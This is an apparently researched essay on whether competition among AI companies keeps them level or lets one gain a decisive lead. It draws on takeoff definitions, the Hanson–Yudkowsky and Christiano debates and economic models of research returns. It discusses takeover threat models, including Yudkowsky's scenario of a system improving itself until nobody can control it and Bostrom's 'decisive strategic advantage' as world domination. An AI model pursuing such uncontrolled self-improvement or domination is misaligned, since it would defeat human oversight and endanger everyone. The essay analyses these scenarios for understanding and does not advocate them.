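# Returns to AI Improvement under Commercial Competition, and Whether One Project Could Gain a Decisive Lead

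## What counts as a lead, a takeoff and a decisive advantage

A handful of companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they often release comparable models within weeks of each other. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this can last. Some argue that competition keeps the companies close together, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and rivals soon match it. Others argue that a single project (a company, laboratory or state programme) could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up, most plausibly by having its AI systems do AI research. The dispute in its present form dates from 2008, and economists have recently begun to build formal models of it.

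The model releases of November 2026 illustrate how close the competition is. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the vendors' own pages, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same price. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 12 models from these three companies and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date, "changed hands again" when Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon with 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gaps were also small one tier below the flagships,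 where Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gives 61 points for Google's model, 59 for Anthropic's and 57 for OpenAI's. Could one of these companies ever gain a permanent lead over the other two?

### How a project makes a more capable model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically. In the first stage, a computer runs enormous quantities of text through the network, compares the network's guess at each next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. In later stages, the network attempts set tasks, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Running the finished model for customers then takes more computing power.

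Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide AI development into two steps. First, researchers use existing AI systems to help them look for better algorithms, such as a better network design or training recipe. They test their ideas in research trials, and the computing power used in these trials is called experimental compute. Then the project trains a new model using its best algorithms, data and a large amount of computing power. Researchers therefore affect the model's abilities only through the algorithms they find, while computing power contributes through both the trials and the final training run.

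This makes it possible to separate better algorithms from more computing power. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given capability. If a new recipe reaches the old result with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues write that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an efficiency gain of about two and a half times a year. They acknowledge that matching an old model at predicting text is a narrow target, and that a fuller account would look at what models can do with their training and at whether a new method helps large models more than small ones.

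Suppose two projects start level, then one doubles its computing power and the other doubles its algorithmic efficiency, with nothing else changed. By definition, their models are still equally capable. A rival can match the first project's extra computing power only by buying chips too, but it might match the second project's algorithms by rediscovering the idea behind them, reading about it, or hiring someone who knows it. Equally capable models can therefore rest on advantages that will last for very different lengths of time. Outsiders have trouble telling which kind of advantage a project has, and Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

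### Ahead in time, in capability, in revenue

A *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. This is what people mean when they say that one company is six months ahead. A *capability lead* is how much more capable the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. The two are easy to confuse because they rise and fall together when progress is steady.

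The capability lead that corresponds to a given time lead depends on the rate of progress. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year on some index and the follower traces the same path six months later. The time lead is six months and the capability lead is 5 points. If both speed up to 40 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the capability lead grows to 20 points. A 5-point gap would then take about six and a half weeks to close instead of six months. So even if rivals always catch up within half a year, that alone doesn't determine how much the leader could do in that time.

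Measuring either lead is awkward. Capability rankings depend on the test. TecAdmin notes that in Anthropic's own results table, Fable 5.2 trails Gemini 4 Carbon on one benchmark of automated work, by 51.4 per cent to 53.9. Release dates are also a rough guide. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google had first shown the series to a small group of cybersecurity partners, after a long gap at the top of the company's range. A company can also keep its strongest model to itself, in which case public rankings leave out the actual frontier. A visible lag need not last, however. Carbon, the model that Fable 5.2 had to beat, was on sale six weeks after Google first showed the series.

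A *commercial lead* is a lead in revenue or users, which can differ from a lead in model quality. In the newsletter *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, the commentator Parekh (2026) rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's models equal in quality in late November, at 174 points each on the measure he used. But he put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Brand, sales staff and price also affect revenue, so a company can lead the market with the second-best model. Revenue still matters to the technical race because it pays for more researchers and chips.

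### Machines that design machines

The companies described so far improve at a similar pace. The expectation that one of them might pull far ahead owes much to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

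The first step is almost true by definition. The second depends on how much each generation of machines adds and how long it takes to arrive. If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. If every generation adds 10 per cent at regular intervals, capability compounds at a steady rate. If each generation also takes less time than the one before, the growth rate itself rises. Cunningham and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* only for growth in which capability would become infinite in finite time, and *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that speeds up while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Other writers use "intelligence explosion" for any very rapid progress that comes from AI improving AI.

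Telling these cases apart requires knowing how strongly an output responds to an input. Economists measure this with the *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If hiring 1 per cent more researchers produces 0.5 per cent more algorithmic improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 as the project grows, doubling the number of researchers produces about 41 per cent more improvements, and the project must quadruple the number to get twice as many improvements.

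Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms make a model 0.8 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent more capable model speeds up the search for further improvements in algorithms by 0.5 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then speeds up that search by 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and much of the recent economic work on the subject is an attempt to estimate the actual values.

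### Takeoff: how fast, how smooth, how local

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who argue over whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow" often have different quantities in mind.

The plainest meaning is speed by the clock. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. If one divides his middle band between the other two, a fast takeoff is over within months and a slow one takes years or longer. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out the formula behind his discussion:

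rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a project doubles its effort while the remaining problems become twice as hard, it improves at the same rate as before. Bostrom also used the term *crossover* for the point beyond which a system's own work accounts for most of its further improvement. The guide illustrates this with Google. If the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as quickly, which is a negligible feedback loop. If Google's products did most of its employees' work, a 10 per cent improvement would make the company close to 10 per cent more productive.

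Measuring takeoff in clock time requires a start and an end point, which are hard to fix because AI systems may well overtake people in some fields years before others. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing definitions, therefore includes several based on economic measures. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even his slow takeoff would seem very fast to people living through it. Tobias Baumann prefers to consider how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity grows.

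Continuity is a separate matter of whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. The catalogue borrows the researcher Katja Grace's measure of a jump, which is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. A takeoff is continuous if it roughly follows the trend extrapolated from past progress. One difficulty is that someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution. A smooth curve can also be extremely steep. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people say "slow" when they mean smooth, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

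Takeoffs also differ in *locality*. A takeoff is local if one project, or a very few, outstrips the rest of the world, and global if the whole economy speeds up together. Locality was central to the 2008 debate between economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is a matter of degree. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to take the form of many specialised services, describes a range between the entire world working to improve a system and a single system improving only itself.

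A takeoff can be fast, sharp or local without being all three. Yudkowsky's scenario combines them, with a single system improving itself until nobody else can control it. Hanson thought that the world economy might come to double within months, which is fast by any standard, but he denied that any one project would get far ahead of the others. A discovery that raised everyone's algorithmic efficiency tenfold on the day of its publication would be a sharp jump with no local leader. A slow, smooth takeoff can also be local. If one project starts level with its rivals and its capability, on some suitable scale, grows by 30 per cent a year while theirs grows by 20, it is more than twice as capable as they are after ten years and about five times as capable after twenty, without any sudden jump. Locality matters most for whether one company can leave the others behind. Speed and continuity matter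 because they affect how long the followers have to respond and whether they see the gap opening.

### When a lead is decisive

Even a very large capability lead might leave rivals in business and their governments in charge of their own territory. Bostrom defined the further step, a *decisive strategic advantage*, as a superiority in technology and other respects that is sufficient for a company, state or AI system to achieve "complete world domination".

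A decisive advantage requires more than superior strength. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to achieve its political aims. He adds that an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation without reliably giving one side control of the world, so it could be extremely dangerous without giving anyone a decisive advantage. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. By the same reasoning, whether an AI system would be decisive depends on how far behind the next-best system is.

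Whether a project could get from the flagship models of November 2026 to world domination depends on several separate questions. The first are how many researchers and how much computing power the next improvement takes, and how much it earns the company that makes it. The earnings depend on how fast rivals copy the improvement. A project that expects to be matched within weeks has only those weeks to recover what it spent. If some lead survives the copying, the next question is whether it shrinks or grows. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses the term in its title for a state in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. If the lead does grow, the last question is whether being far ahead in AI gives a project power over rivals that have their own armies, laws and factories.

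## The argument that competition uses up the cheap improvements

A simple economic argument suggests that the leading companies will stay close together:

1. A more capable AI system is worth a great deal to the company that owns it.
2. Many companies with plenty of money and skilled staff therefore look for improvements.
3. If an improvement costs much less than it is worth, one of them soon finds it and makes it.
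4. The improvements left over at any moment are therefore those that cost about as much as they are worth, or more.
5. A project that wants to get ahead must then pay close to full value for each further gain, so it cannot leap ahead cheaply.

Paul Christiano came close to this argument in an online debate with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said he would be surprised if research and development produced something worth far more than was spent on it, although even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case selected because it had worked well. He expected individual projects to make sudden gains all the time, for instance when somebody tells a struggling team about a technique it has missed. But he thought the projects at the frontier had already "picked the low hanging fruit".

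### What free entry does to a bargain

Suppose that an improvement is worth $100 million to the company that finds it first and nothing to the others. Each company that tries must spend $10 million, and all have the same chance of winning. If four companies try, each has a one-in-four chance of winning $100 million, so its expected profit after spending is $15 million. That profit attracts more companies. Once ten are trying, each has a one-in-ten chance, so the expected profit is zero and no other company has a reason to join. Together the ten spend $100 million, the full value of the improvement.

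If n companies each spend c in pursuit of a prize worth V, each expects to make V/n − c. Companies stop entering when n = V/c, at which point total spending, nc, equals V. This assumes that anyone may join, which economists call *free entry*. The assumption is common in models of patent races, including an early one in Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), in which a company that spends more can expect to make the discovery sooner.

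Free entry removes the expected profit, but a company can still profit by luck. The winner in the example paid $10 million for something worth $100 million. Whether luck can put one company far ahead depends on how large the prizes are. If the ten companies run a hundred such races, each will win about ten, and a company would have to be very lucky to win twenty. If all the value comes from a single breakthrough, the company that makes it gets everything. So the argument holds only if progress consists of many modest improvements, an assumption missing from its five steps.

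V also has to be the value that a company can keep. If rivals would copy the $100 million improvement so quickly that its inventor could earn only $20 million from it, no company would spend $50 million to find it. The improvement would stay undiscovered, even though it would be a bargain for any project that could keep it secret. A market in which companies quickly copy each other may therefore contain more undiscovered bargains than the argument implies.

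### When research itself becomes cheaper

Suppose the companies have made every improvement that costs less than $100 million, and that five are left. Each would be worth $100 million, but they would cost $150 million, $300 million, $600 million, $900 million and $2 billion, so nobody makes them. Then a new AI research tool cuts the cost of all research to a tenth. The five now cost $15 million, $30 million, $60 million, $90 million and $200 million. A company with the tool could spend $195 million on the first four, which are worth $400 million.

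If the cost of research fell tenfold, every project that now costs between V and 10V would become worthwhile at once. The argument therefore applies only to the cheap improvements available at today's cost of research, and AI systems that can do research would lower that cost.

Competition would eliminate the $205 million surplus if all the companies got the tool at about the same time. Their costs would fall by the same amount, they would all pursue the same four improvements, and free entry would remove the surplus as it removed the profits in the first example. But if one company has the tool to itself for six months and each improvement takes six weeks, it can make all four before any rival finds even one worth attempting. If its rivals get the tool after six weeks, it has time for only one. A company gets this kind of head start when it reserves its best model for its own researchers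 before selling it.

One of the four improvements might make research cheaper again, enough to make the $2 billion project affordable. How far this process could continue depends on how quickly the remaining ideas become more expensive, which economists have tried to measure. A head start of a few weeks also matters more when research is fast, a point the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo developed in 2019.

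Christiano accepted a limit of this kind on his own view, saying he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if the world went from having spent a total of $100 billion on AI research to spending $1 trillion in a single year. A sudden rise in spending has much the same effect as a sudden fall in costs, because both make improvements affordable that nobody has yet searched for.

### Many small innovations or a few large ones

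Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how large the gains from improving AI are. They began in blog posts in 2008 and debated in person in 2011. The collected debate, including later essays, is about 700 pages long. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted to an online forum in 2023, quotes the main passages. "FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a local takeoff lasting only weeks or hours.

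Hanson expected AI to develop as most technologies have. He wrote that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He thought the size of insights roughly follows a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. He also expected AI designs to become more alike. He wrote that new technologies tend to start out in a "dizzying variety of styles", as cars did when some ran on steam, and later settle on one standard form. Once most AI systems share a design, an improvement to one is easy to apply to another.

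A single team will therefore struggle to outrun everyone else. Suppose a team makes 2 per cent of its field's innovations and keeps them secret while using everybody else's. Its lead is only that 2 per cent. If the others shut it out in response, it has only its own 2 per cent to work with, while they share the rest. Hanson foresaw very rapid growth, but he expected it to come from AI systems and their owners trading improvements with one another.

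Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from a system that could overtake people, and that a small group might find them. He also expected an AI's improvements to stay and compound within that system. The AI projects he knew of had incompatible designs, and he argued that an AI could change its own source code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI written in different code. He did not expect the price of hardware to be an obstacle, because he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996.

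If Yudkowsky was right, competition among well-funded companies does little to prevent one project from gaining a decisive lead. The companies can be good at finding modest improvements and still miss the one that would create such a lead, and another group could find it without their level of funding.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more precise. The paper's central quantity is the *return on cognitive reinvestment*, which is how much more mental work an AI system can do after a project has put a given amount of mental work into improving it. As with Good's chain of machines, the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink from one round to the next, if they shrink at all. The number of rival companies is not a factor, so a project with high enough returns could pull far ahead even with many competitors.

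Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argued to Christiano in 2021 that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some small changes in design must produce very large gains in ability. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky also imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips, as human engineers did. Dividing that time by a million gives 47 seconds. Alexander points out that other inputs would limit progress long before design time fell that far, and the chips would still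 have to be manufactured.

The example makes a strong case that progress could speed up enormously, but a weaker one that a single project would get ahead, because any company that ran such minds would speed up too. The paper also doesn't settle how much intelligence a given investment in AI research yields, which would decide the question. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its own curve for this relationship and say which curves it thinks history has ruled out, but he had no measured curve for AI research.

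### The slightly worse version that comes first

By 2018 Christiano had taken over as the leading defender of gradual progress. His essay from that year, *Takeoff Speeds*, starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as useful and many people are trying, somebody will build and use it before the better one exists.

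He applied this to the money companies raise. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half that sum to train a less powerful AI that could transform the economy, and could have collected six months of enormous profits. Some company would have done so, and others would have copied it. The first extremely powerful AI would then appear in a world already full of very powerful ones, and its owner would face rivals with almost equal economic and military strength.

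Christiano treated self-improvement in the same way, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In the 2021 debate he described a system that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. Research might double its speed again six months later, and once more three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, all the doublings after the first fit into a single year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff could end very abruptly. It differs from Yudkowsky's picture in that the acceleration begins gradually, with tools that many companies already have. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

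The essay's conclusion about rivals depends on how much less valuable a slightly less capable model is. A company whose model is 5 per cent less capable than the leader's is a serious competitor if value rises in proportion to capability, but it may not be a competitor if the last 5 per cent makes the difference between an AI that helps researchers and one that can replace them.

### Secrets and thresholds

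Yudkowsky disputed this link between capability and value in September 2021, when he commented on the essay passage by passage. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), published his comments and the debate that followed on 22 November. He argued that a forerunner with 95 per cent of a technology often has nowhere near 10 per cent of its effect. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 per cent of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency, released a year before Bitcoin with almost all the same ideas, had a tenth of its transactions.

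He also doubted that companies could make much money from the slightly worse AI, because regulation would prevent it. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time went on bureaucracy, so a somewhat better AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Christiano replied that there was plenty to improve in factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that every country was unlikely to refuse such improvements. So far the evidence supports Christiano. By Parekh's figures for November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $150 billion a year, so AI well short of Yudkowsky's "literally revolutionary" kind can evidently make a lot of money under existing laws.

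Yudkowsky's third objection concerns the central assumption of the free-entry argument. He said that Christiano's view leaves no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls *secrets*, facts that people could discover but that few yet know. The view requires every powerful company to see which line of research leads to the most capable AI, know roughly what it will be worth, and have already invested accordingly. Otherwise somebody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He said that big advances often happen "where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

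Yudkowsky did not claim to know that such a secret exists. He allowed that the path might lie through the small improvements dozens of companies were already making, but said nobody should assume so. He added that a company can gain a lead even in a crowded field. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had an advantage over rivals who were also investing billions, as Intel did before it.

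The two also discussed Nvidia, whose graphics chips most AI projects use. Christiano believed that Nvidia sold them at ten times their cost because it was ahead of its competitors. He thought others had had little reason to catch up while the market was small, and predicted that the markup would shrink now that so much money was at stake. But Nvidia became the world's most valuable listed company in 2024, with very high profit margins on AI chips. The case shows that a leader can keep a large advantage for years after everyone has noticed how valuable it is. It does not refute the free-entry argument, since rivals may have spent a great deal competing for those profits.

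### What the historical cases show

Alexander calls this part of the dispute "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's analogy with one of its own. Christiano's favourite examples were the industrial revolution, chess programs, ships and computers, all of which improved fairly steadily. Yudkowsky's were the aeroplane, the nuclear chain reaction, the program AlphaGo and the evolution of humans from apes. Yudkowsky's examples are more useful for testing the competition argument, because if large, cheap improvements happen anywhere, some should be among these cases.

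The history of the aeroplane supports his claim about secrets. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department to build a flying machine, which crashed into the Potomac River twice in 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, having spent about $1,000. They had concentrated on control and tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. Langley had missed this cheaper solution despite a large budget and a strong motive. But the Wrights' first aeroplane was of little use. Its longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds, and they did not deliver an aircraft to the US Army until 1909. That summer Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in a machine of his own design. By the time aeroplanes had much military or commercial value, several manufacturers could build them.

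A nuclear chain reaction has a true threshold. Each neutron in a pile of uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves practically none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 million. Yudkowsky used this example to answer Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvement. He said that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one in Chicago in 1942, but only an hour before. The example shows that a tiny change in an input can produce a huge change in the result, however many people are working on the problem.

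The atomic bomb, however, is a poor example of a cheap leap. Physicists published the discovery of fission in 1939, several governments were interested in a bomb, and the American project cost about $2 billion. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

Alexander also questions whether AI has a multiplication factor at all. A chain reaction loses neutrons, but an AI keeps the improvements it makes, so any system that can go on improving itself is "critical" in some sense. The important question is how long the next improvement takes. It may take longer than the last because the easiest ideas have been used, or less time because the AI is now smarter. We can learn little about which effect is stronger from a change in the factor from 0.999 to 1.001.

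AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, is a more relevant example. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were spending billions on software at the time, but no other medium-sized team with Google's specialised chips was trying to build a similar system. Christiano replied that one of the strongest earlier Go programs was mostly the work of a single programmer. He argued that a jump should be expected when a large laboratory takes over from individuals, and put this one at a few years of ordinary progress. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. On either account, the gains were available because few people had looked for them. DeepMind's lead was also short, since volunteers had a superhuman open program, Leela Zero, within about a year of DeepMind's final paper on Go.

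The remaining objection compares humans with chimpanzees, and Christiano himself has called it the best argument on the other side. The two species are biologically similar, but only humans build spacecraft. Christiano answered that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for their skill at science or technology, so it could miss simple changes that would have made them much better at both for millions of years. AI companies look for usefulness directly and will make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but most companies do not forget. Yudkowsky replied that selection had not favoured humans for science either. It had favoured them for things like chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the same abilities turned out to be enough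 for nuclear engineering. Christiano's answer gives a reason why evolution might have missed an easy gain, but it is not evidence of how large the gains that companies have yet to find are.

Single cases can only show what is possible. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for jumps and found ten large, well-documented ones, each equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. They had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the share among all technological trends is probably lower. Several of the jumps were also in measures of limited importance. The Paris Gun of the First World War, for example, fired shells higher than any earlier weapon but achieved little militarily.

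Together, the cases support the competition argument within limits. Small groups have made large advances with few resources where few others were looking, and AI is no longer neglected. Competition gives less protection against a sudden jump at a threshold, because a well-funded field can reach a threshold without anyone knowing in advance where it is. The dispute about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which Alexander also recounts, suggests that AI may have such thresholds, since what people could do with the GPT models changed abruptly while their scores on a standard test of predicting text improved smoothly. Matthew Barnett observed that the models had mostly stayed on the existing trend in that test. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from that trend at what point the models would become useful.

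### How the 2008 predictions turned out

The review of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate evaluates each forecast by whether Hanson's readers or Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. It gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. The reviewer thinks the result could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weights the topics.

Hanson's worst forecast was that serious AI projects would import the database of Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts about the world by hand. He thought Cyc was promising, while Yudkowsky called most of it bogus. Today's language models don't use it. Hanson also thought the first human-level machines were slightly more likely to be scanned and simulated human brains than conventional programs. That now looks wrong, although both men were very unsure about dates.

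Yudkowsky's worst prediction was that better algorithms would matter far more than computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the computing power behind the largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which is a fair description of those years. Some readers thought the review's judgement too harsh on Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers on AI than with today's chips. Another replied that from 2012 to 2020 algorithms became about 44 times as efficient, while the computing power in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. The relative importance of algorithms and computing power matters for the competition argument because a basement team might find a clever algorithm but cannot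 buy a data centre.

Hanson's forecast that one project's improvements would help the others bears most directly on leads, and the reviewer finds him "entirely correct." Most AI systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. Commenters raised serious objections, though. One thought that Yudkowsky had meant improvements in what a system has learned, and companies do mostly train each new model from scratch. Another replied that small teams already pass abilities from GPT-4 to other models by training on its outputs. Hanson was therefore right that designs would converge and spread, but how far learned abilities spread is less settled.

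On other topics the reviewer declines to name a winner. Yudkowsky had dismissed the importance of accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying human games, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky has claimed that systems like GPT-3 support his view because they have simple designs and do many things well, whereas Hanson expected each field to need separate work. The reviewer looked for a clear prediction of this in the debate and found none. A commenter nevertheless gave Yudkowsky an "obvious advantage" on general-purpose AI and on its early arrival, and gave Hanson the same on computing power, large investments and projects that sell their output to the world.

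Yudkowsky believes that events have refuted Hanson. He told Christiano that progress from 2015 to 2020 had been even more sudden than he had predicted, and he counted that as his own mistake. But none of these assessments settles the main question of the 2008 debate. The close race of November 2026 is what Hanson would have expected at this stage, but it does not contradict Yudkowsky's forecast, which is about what happens once an AI system can improve itself with little human help.

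Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that people could check sooner, but the two struggled to find any. According to Alexander, they settled on a bet about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The early date counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but the two companies announced their results within days of each other.

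## How much research each further improvement costs

The earlier example of five undiscovered improvements used made-up costs that rose from $150 million to $2 billion. The more steeply real costs rise, the fewer improvements a project with a better research tool can make before the next one is again too expensive. Economists usually study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, and several recent papers apply it to AI algorithms.

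### The Jones model

The model consists of one equation:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ ("A dot") is how much it rises per year. L is research effort, which for now can mean the number of researchers. Jones's version also includes a constant for each researcher's productivity, but choosing suitable units makes it equal to 1.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of yearly improvements with respect to research effort. It is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the *stepping-on-toes* effect. He calls the effect of β *fishing out*, since β measures how much harder the remaining ideas are to find once researchers have caught the easy ones. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

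Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by 29 per cent every time efficiency doubles, whereas if β is zero, it stays constant.

With a positive β, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing too. L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If effort grows at the rate g_L and efficiency at the rate g_A, then L^λ grows at λ·g_L and A^β at β·g_A. Setting these equal gives

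r = g_A / g_L = λ/β

The ratio r is the *return to research*. Its attraction is that one can estimate it from two growth rates, without measuring duplication and difficulty separately. (These are continuous growth rates, so something that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.)

The return, r, also determines how much a project must increase its research effort to keep improving at the same pace. When efficiency doubles, A^β rises by a factor of 2^β. To restore the old growth rate, L^λ must rise by the same factor, so the project must multiply its effort by 2^(β/λ), which is 2^(1/r). If r is 0.5, it needs four times the effort to make the next doubling as quickly as the last. If r is 1, it needs twice the effort, and if r is 2, about 1.4 times. Over ten doublings, which make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, effort must grow a millionfold if r is 0.5, a thousandfold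 if r is 1, and 32-fold if r is 2.

### Harder ideas in other industries

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided a measure of an industry's progress, such as the growth of crop yields, by its effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. If ideas were not getting harder to find, this ratio would stay constant.

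"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, fell in almost every area it examined. In the most famous case, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in most of the American companies studied. For the United States economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

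The paper finds that ideas were getting harder to find both in chips and in the whole economy, but to very different degrees. The number of transistors grew by about 35 per cent a year (in continuous terms) and research effort by about 7 per cent, so the return to research in chips was roughly 5. Each doubling required only about 15 per cent more effort than the one before, which chip makers could easily supply. For the whole economy, the paper puts β at about 3 if researchers do not duplicate each other's work. This implies a return of about one third, so a doubling of productivity would raise the required effort more than eightfold.

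### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) estimates the return to research in computer chess. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares how quickly efficiency doubles in several fields with how quickly research inputs grow. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) use data on computer vision, in which programs learn to recognise images. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) study vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a new one, which mainly concerns how efficiently a finished model can do a fixed task.

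| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
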